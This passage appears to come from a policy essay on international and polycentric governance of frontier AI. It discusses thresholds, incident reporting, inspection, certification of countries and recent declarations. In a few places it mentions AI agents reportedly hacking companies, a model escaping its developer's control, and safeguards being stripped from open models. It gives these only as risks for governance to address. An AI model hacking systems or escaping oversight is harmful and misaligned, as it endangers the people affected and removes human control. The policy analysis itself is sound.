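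Data protection offers some support for dividing authority among several bodies. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's regulator that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The regulator declined to investigate. Schrems went to an Irish court, which referred the question to the European Court of Justice, and in 2015 that court struck down the agreement behind the transfers. With only one authority, the regulator's refusal would have ended the matter. The victory was incomplete because companies kept transferring data on other legal grounds.

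People in weaker states sometimes benefit as well. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear a case accusing Meta of promoting posts that incited violence during Ethiopia's civil war. Two of the petitioners were Ethiopian, including the son of a professor who was murdered after hostile posts about him appeared on Facebook.

While the US federal government resists regulation, people who can't persuade Congress can still try their state legislature. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI issued a joint statement calling reports that AI agents had hacked companies a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

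More forums don't help everyone equally. Large companies can appeal in all of them, while an ordinary person may be able to afford one appeal or none. Appeals also usually come after the harm. Schrems waited over two years for his ruling, and the Ethiopian plaintiffs waited about as long just to learn that the court could hear their case. Such delays may be tolerable for a claim about data or compensation, but they make an appeal useless for stopping a training run.

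Chalmers concedes that adding more nested institutions cannot undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies. He also thinks that protecting the weights of frontier models and setting thresholds for dangerous abilities require coordination by a state or between states, so he does not leave these tasks to professional bodies and local communities alone.

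## How much world-level rule does a polycentric order need?

Every working polycentric order has had some shared rules. Lakewood and its county both obeyed Californian law, and the pumpers in the West Basin could take anyone who cheated to court. The governments that host frontier developers have no comparable law or court above them, so they would have to agree on shared rules themselves. Obvious candidates for a world-level rule are protecting weights and setting danger thresholds, the two tasks that Chalmers does not leave to professional bodies and communities.

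A polycentric order could have a global core, a small set of rules that bind every authority, and leave all other decisions to countries, companies and communities. Governments could agree on a short list of rules more easily than a long one, but the list would still have to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Five candidates for the core

Governments need a common danger threshold before they can apply any other rule, because they have to know which models the rule covers. Compute is the easiest to measure, since developers can estimate it before training. But a fixed compute threshold soon stops matching the danger as training becomes more efficient. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave 10²⁴ operations as an example of a level above which models would need a licence, and said regulators would have to adjust it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted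 more than 30 models trained with at least ten times that much compute. An abstract published with *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for rules whose proxy measure stops working.

Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly than compute does, but developers can run them only after at least part of the training. A sensible rule would use compute to determine which models need tests, and the test results to determine which projects must stop.

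Governments have been slow to agree on the details. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared criteria for AI risks and compatible testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all 20 now regulate the same four functions in similar terms. But of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea base their definition on a property of the model itself and give a number for it. Governments evidently agree more about which functions to regulate than about which models the rules should cover, and this comparison leaves out the United States and China.

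A duty to report serious incidents would be the easiest rule to adopt. It needs a shared definition, a deadline and a secure channel, and governments accepted a similar duty for nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 by nine heads of state or government and nine companies, supports a common classification of AI incidents and sharing information about serious ones. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help. One obstacle is that a report can help a rival by revealing how capable a model is and how someone got past its safeguards. A short first notice without technical details would avoid most of this problem.

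Inspection is harder. If inspectors visit a random tenth of all large data centres each month, they have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of visiting the site of a six-month forbidden training run while it is under way. Visiting a quarter each month raises the chance to 82%. But the inspectors also have to know about every site and be able to recognise a forbidden run. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit outlined a way to recognise such runs, in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights and the developer would have to show that its declared training had produced them.

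Inspectors might also steal secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave the inspection of companies mostly to national regulators, who would shield developers' secrets from any international body. This works only if other governments trust the regulator, so it is least useful between the United States and China. A better model for these two countries is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, where they could check what came out without learning how it was made.

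A rule for stopping a project needs a working off switch, an official with the authority to use it, and a condition for restarting. In Paris the companies promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but did not say who could order them to do so. The tools for a wider slowdown don't exist yet, and staff including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta petitioned Washington for them in July, according to Fortune (2026).

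Deciding when to lift a limit may be the most neglected part of an agreement to restrict AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a good condition for lifting a limit should track the level of risk and be easy to verify, and that these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it can arrive before AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety better, but a government that disagreed with the council might feel it had lost control of its own policy.

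The last candidate is a way to settle disputes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on how they handle cross-border disputes over AI, conduct joint investigations and enforce rules against foreign providers. These national abilities are useful, but a dispute over a secret training run would also need a forum that both sides accept.

Such a forum could be modest. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission to discuss arms control complaints in private. It resolved many small misunderstandings but worked badly in a serious case. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow did not admit the breach until 1989. A dispute over a training run would need an interim rule, such as a pause while experts from both sides examine the evidence. A binding court seems unrealistic. The United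 States rejected a ruling by the International Court of Justice over its actions in Nicaragua in 1986, and China rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea in 2016.

### A network with no centre

Komaitis would build the shared rules without a new institution. In Komaitis's view, the most serious shortage is of people outside the companies who can understand and test frontier models. Governments without such people depend on the companies they regulate for evidence. A new body in Geneva or New York would not solve this problem if it had to get its evidence from the same companies.

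Komaitis's model is the Internet, where separate bodies manage technical standards, numerical addresses and domain names. He proposes testing centres in many countries, each studying the risks it is best placed to see. A researcher in Nairobi might find a problem in a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

Komaitis's network still needs shared rules. He lists common standards for evaluation and reporting, trusted ways to exchange sensitive information, accreditation for testing centres and controlled access to models. Access is the most difficult because a developer can refuse it unless a law requires it, and only a few governments could enforce such a law.

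Komaitis concedes that AI's architecture is far more concentrated than the Internet's. Earlier in the year, *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) contrasted AI with the early Internet, whose decentralised design resisted central control. This concentration weakens the analogy considerably, but the network is still worth building because inspectors and treaty bodies would need the same experts.

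### Recognising one another's certificates

In international trade, a buyer in Madrid can already rely on a test done in Seoul. A laboratory or certifier checks the product, a national accreditation body checks the certifier, and accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another. Two international networks, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), run the agreements that make this possible. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes extending these agreements to AI, using certification to connect different national systems.

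Companies would have a good reason to take part, because one certificate would let them enter several markets without repeating tests. Governments could keep different laws as long as they accepted the same evidence. For medical software or hiring tools, this might be enough world-level rule.

Mutual recognition of certificates suits dangerous models less well. Companies value certificates because they help sell products, so a developer that uses a model only internally may never ask for one. If one country's certifiers are careless, their errors also spread to every country that accepts their certificates. Trager and colleagues note that the International Electrotechnical Commission's system bars countries from duplicating one another's tests, so that no government can use extra tests to obstruct foreign products. That rule is sensible for products such as kettles, but each government should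 keep the right to retest a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, and to suspend its recognition of a careless country's certificates.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose putting more pressure on careless countries. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies, for having adequate laws and being able to enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of products that rely on AI, and could also stop selling them chips.

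National regulators would handle most of the daily regulation. Under one version of the standards, they would license the training and release of frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to account for their chips, protect the models they host and refuse unlicensed customers. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still impose the penalties itself.

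Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national safety regulators but can't ground a plane. Governments enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses foreign regulators itself. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until Mexico regained the rating in 2023. This put pressure on Mexico because its airlines badly needed the American market.

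Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' controls on money laundering. They report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But the task force's own 2022 review found that many countries still had serious difficulty making their laws work in practice. An AI organisation could likewise certify countries that have good laws but do little to enforce them.

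Some countries might join but fail to punish others that break the rules. To prevent this, certification could require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Penalties would then apply by default, and a government would have to change its law to spare an offender. Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version could unravel if a major market left.

Suppose a country could earn $20 billion a year by hosting a developer that others had turned away, and would lose $50 billion a year if the whole world cut off its AI trade. If only certified countries cut it off, and they account for 70% of that trade, the penalty is $35 billion and the country complies. If a great power with 35% of the trade then leaves the certified group, the penalty falls to $17.5 billion and hosting becomes profitable. A second country faces the same penalty but would earn only $15 billion by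 hosting, so it still complies. But if the first country's departure removes another 6% of the trade, the penalty falls to $14.5 billion and the second country leaves too.

No such organisation existed by December 2026, although parts of the plan did. The European Union can already keep an unsafe model out of its market, and American export controls show that access to chips can be used as leverage. But both are decisions by one authority. A rival is unlikely to accept certification unless meeting the standards would get it the chips. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, which would remove much of China's reason to join.

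### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The idea of a new institution gained support on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Region | Signatories at publication |
|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland) |
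| Rest of Europe | Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
| Asia and the Middle East | Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Lawrence Wong (Singapore) |
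| Elsewhere | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |

The signatories ask companies to develop safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

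The wording is cautious. The signatories name neither a threshold nor a penalty, and an institution that convenes governments can make them talk but can't halt a project. In an appeal a year earlier, AI experts had gone further in some respects. Gizmodo reported that they wanted any agreement to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders could audit, and an independent body to oversee it, though they too left the details to governments. The vaguer wording of 2026 may have helped attract heads of government, and Komaitis counted more than 30 countries by October.

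Neither the United States nor China signed (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). Two days later, Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described how far apart the American president and other leaders were at the UN. The signatories still have some leverage through Dutch chipmaking machines and access to the European market. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also belong to WAICO, so they could raise the proposal in Shanghai.

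France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which had not been among the first signatories in September, signed the Paris Declaration. So did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, although the US government did not. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. That criticism is fair, since the text has no penalties, but the promised common format for publishing test results would be useful to any stronger institution.

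### Global rules for catastrophe only

Governments might accept a world-level rule more readily if they knew it would not extend to other matters. *The Digital Gorilla* would limit worldwide coordination to existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility. It argues that complete uniformity would be politically impossible and would prevent countries from learning from one another's different approaches.

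A core of world-level rules limited to catastrophic risks would be narrower still and probably easier to agree on. China and the United States are unlikely to reach a common view of free speech or privacy in time to govern the next generation of models. They don't need one to agree on catastrophic risks, because both would suffer from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control. Technical compatibility mostly doesn't need a world-level rule either, since standards bodies already handle it.

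*The Digital Gorilla* recommends lean central bodies with high authority and warns of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. It would also move functions to the centre when risks grow quickly and back again when central rules become too rigid. The paper acknowledges that its analysis depends on the institutions of liberal democracies with market economies. An agreement with China could not rely on independent courts in both countries to return powers from the centre, so the text would have to specify when and how to return them.

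People would still argue about where world-level rule should end. A model that finds flaws in banking software could be an ordinary crime problem or the start of a financial collapse. The world-level rules could list specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control, instead of giving officials a general power over "catastrophic" AI. A list will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, but it lets governments see what they are agreeing to.

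### Three hard cases

The four designs look most different when something goes wrong. A developer might move its training to a small country with cheap energy and no safety law, a great power might refuse to join the arrangement, or thieves might steal a dangerous model's weights and publish them.

| Design | A company moves to a permissive state | A great power refuses to join | A dangerous model's weights leak |
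|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a central body | Testers can warn others, but the training continues | The others cooperate without access to that country's models | Members quickly share warnings and fixes |
| Mutual recognition | Other countries can reject its products | Its exporters may still seek certificates, but secret and military projects escape | Certificates don't cover altered copies |
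| Certification of countries with trade limits | The host loses chips and markets, and will often give in | Works on the others if enough trade remains inside, but may unravel | Security rules make leaks less likely, and large data centres can refuse to run copies |
| New institution as in the September call | It can bring governments together to agree on a response | It can meet without that country or invite it to talks | It can coordinate an emergency meeting |

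Trade limits work best against a company that moves to a permissive country. The calculation for permissive countries assumed that governments faced no consequences for giving permission, and certification changes that. A small country hosting a frontier project would need foreign customers and a steady supply of foreign chips and spare parts. Even so, the limits must take effect before the country has all the chips it needs, because a training run may finish within a few months, before the loss of trade hurts.

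All four designs would have trouble if a great power refused to join, but the problem would differ between the United States and China. If the United States stayed out, the other members would lose the main supplier of AI chips. Their only means of withholding chips from it would be Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, which depend on American technology or protection. If China stayed out, the members would have little new to threaten it with, because American export controls already keep the best chips from it. They could offer to relax some controls if China joined, though this would help it catch up.

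The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. Despite Ukraine's repeated requests, it did not add Russia to its blacklist, which included North Korea and Iran, because several members objected. Clubs that enforce rules through trade tend to be firmer with weak countries than with strong ones, so an AI certification scheme would probably work best where the danger is smallest.

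None of the designs can recall leaked weights. The network is probably the most useful after a leak, because testers in many countries can work out what the model makes possible and help others prepare. Certification is more useful before a leak, since licensed developers would have to guard their weights. Its control over data centres would catch only large users, because the suggested threshold is 1,000 advanced chips and eight are enough to run many powerful open models. In Paris, developers acknowledged the danger of people stripping safeguards from open models, but their promised off switches cover only systems they still control.

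The four designs can be combined. Governments could start with the network and mutual recognition, which require little political agreement, and then add trade limits for a short list of dangerous projects. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a smaller group of countries could adopt stricter rules than the global minimum. But even all four together would not make a determined great power stop.

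### Would a strong core be a world authority?

If a core became strong enough to stop the United States or China, critics could object that the world had acquired the single decision procedure that polycentric governance was meant to avoid. Somebody would decide that a project was too dangerous, and even the strongest state would have to obey. This objection applies Hobbes's and Austin's argument about the final maker of law to the whole world. But if the core can't stop a great power, it fails when it is needed most.

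Defenders of polycentric governance should accept part of this objection. A body that could forbid a training run anywhere would be a single world-level procedure for that question. But it would not decide which chatbots schools may use, how courts compensate victims or whether a city allows robotaxis. Vincent Ostrom allowed for centralized elements in a mainly polycentric system, so one narrow global rule would not turn the whole order into a world government.

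The rule may not stay narrow. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council itself determines what counts as a threat to peace. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, a use of the term that the Charter's drafters are unlikely to have had in mind. The decision was reasonable, but it shows how a body that interprets its own mandate can extend it. An AI authority that decided what was "dangerous" could extend its control from bioweapons to political speech.

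Members of the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits by vote, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. An AI agreement could similarly let members update the threshold for a listed danger by vote, and require ratification to add a danger to the list. Ratification would protect governments from being bound by rules on new dangers without their consent. But it would also delay the response to an unexpected danger, so the agreement might allow temporary additions that lapse after a few months.

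Divided enforcement also protects against the tyranny that critics of world government fear. Under jurisdictional certification, the world body has no police or chips of its own. It can report that a country has broken the rules, and each member government then applies its own trade laws. If someone captured the body and used it to persecute a country, the members could refuse to act. The irrigators Elinor Ostrom studied had a more direct version of this arrangement, since they monitored and fined one another.

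Dividing enforcement makes it harder to stop a great power. The United States and its partners hold most of the control over chips, so China might see divided enforcement as enforcement by its rivals. Finke describes a more equal arrangement, drawn from other proposals, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would restrain great powers without placing anyone above them, but it would also let a single government stop everyone's projects for bad reasons. Finke does not assume that the parties will have such a system. Without it, he expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

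Expiry clauses keep a power from becoming permanent merely because nobody acts to end it. Finke looked at the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found that none specified criteria for when the treaty as a whole should end. For AI, he recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. But a fixed date lets developers prepare to race as soon as it arrives. It also doesn't guarantee that the treaty will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

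Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members should have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. At the fastest rate in the UN panel's report, the size of the tasks AI agents can take on could double during the notice period. Longer notice would give other countries more time to react, but a government that felt trapped might secretly break the agreement instead of leaving it.

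Narrow scope, divided enforcement and expiry therefore do a good deal to reduce the danger of world tyranny. They do much less to stop a great power that is determined to go ahead, because each makes the core easier to escape. A core with these limits can restrain the United States and China only while both agree to it.

States can still achieve a lot by consent. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, and no world authority ordered Washington or Moscow to dismantle them. The end of the Cold War explains part of the fall, but treaties with mutual inspections let each side cut its arsenal without trusting the other's word. However, these agreements have proved easy to leave. The United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The last treaty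 limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.
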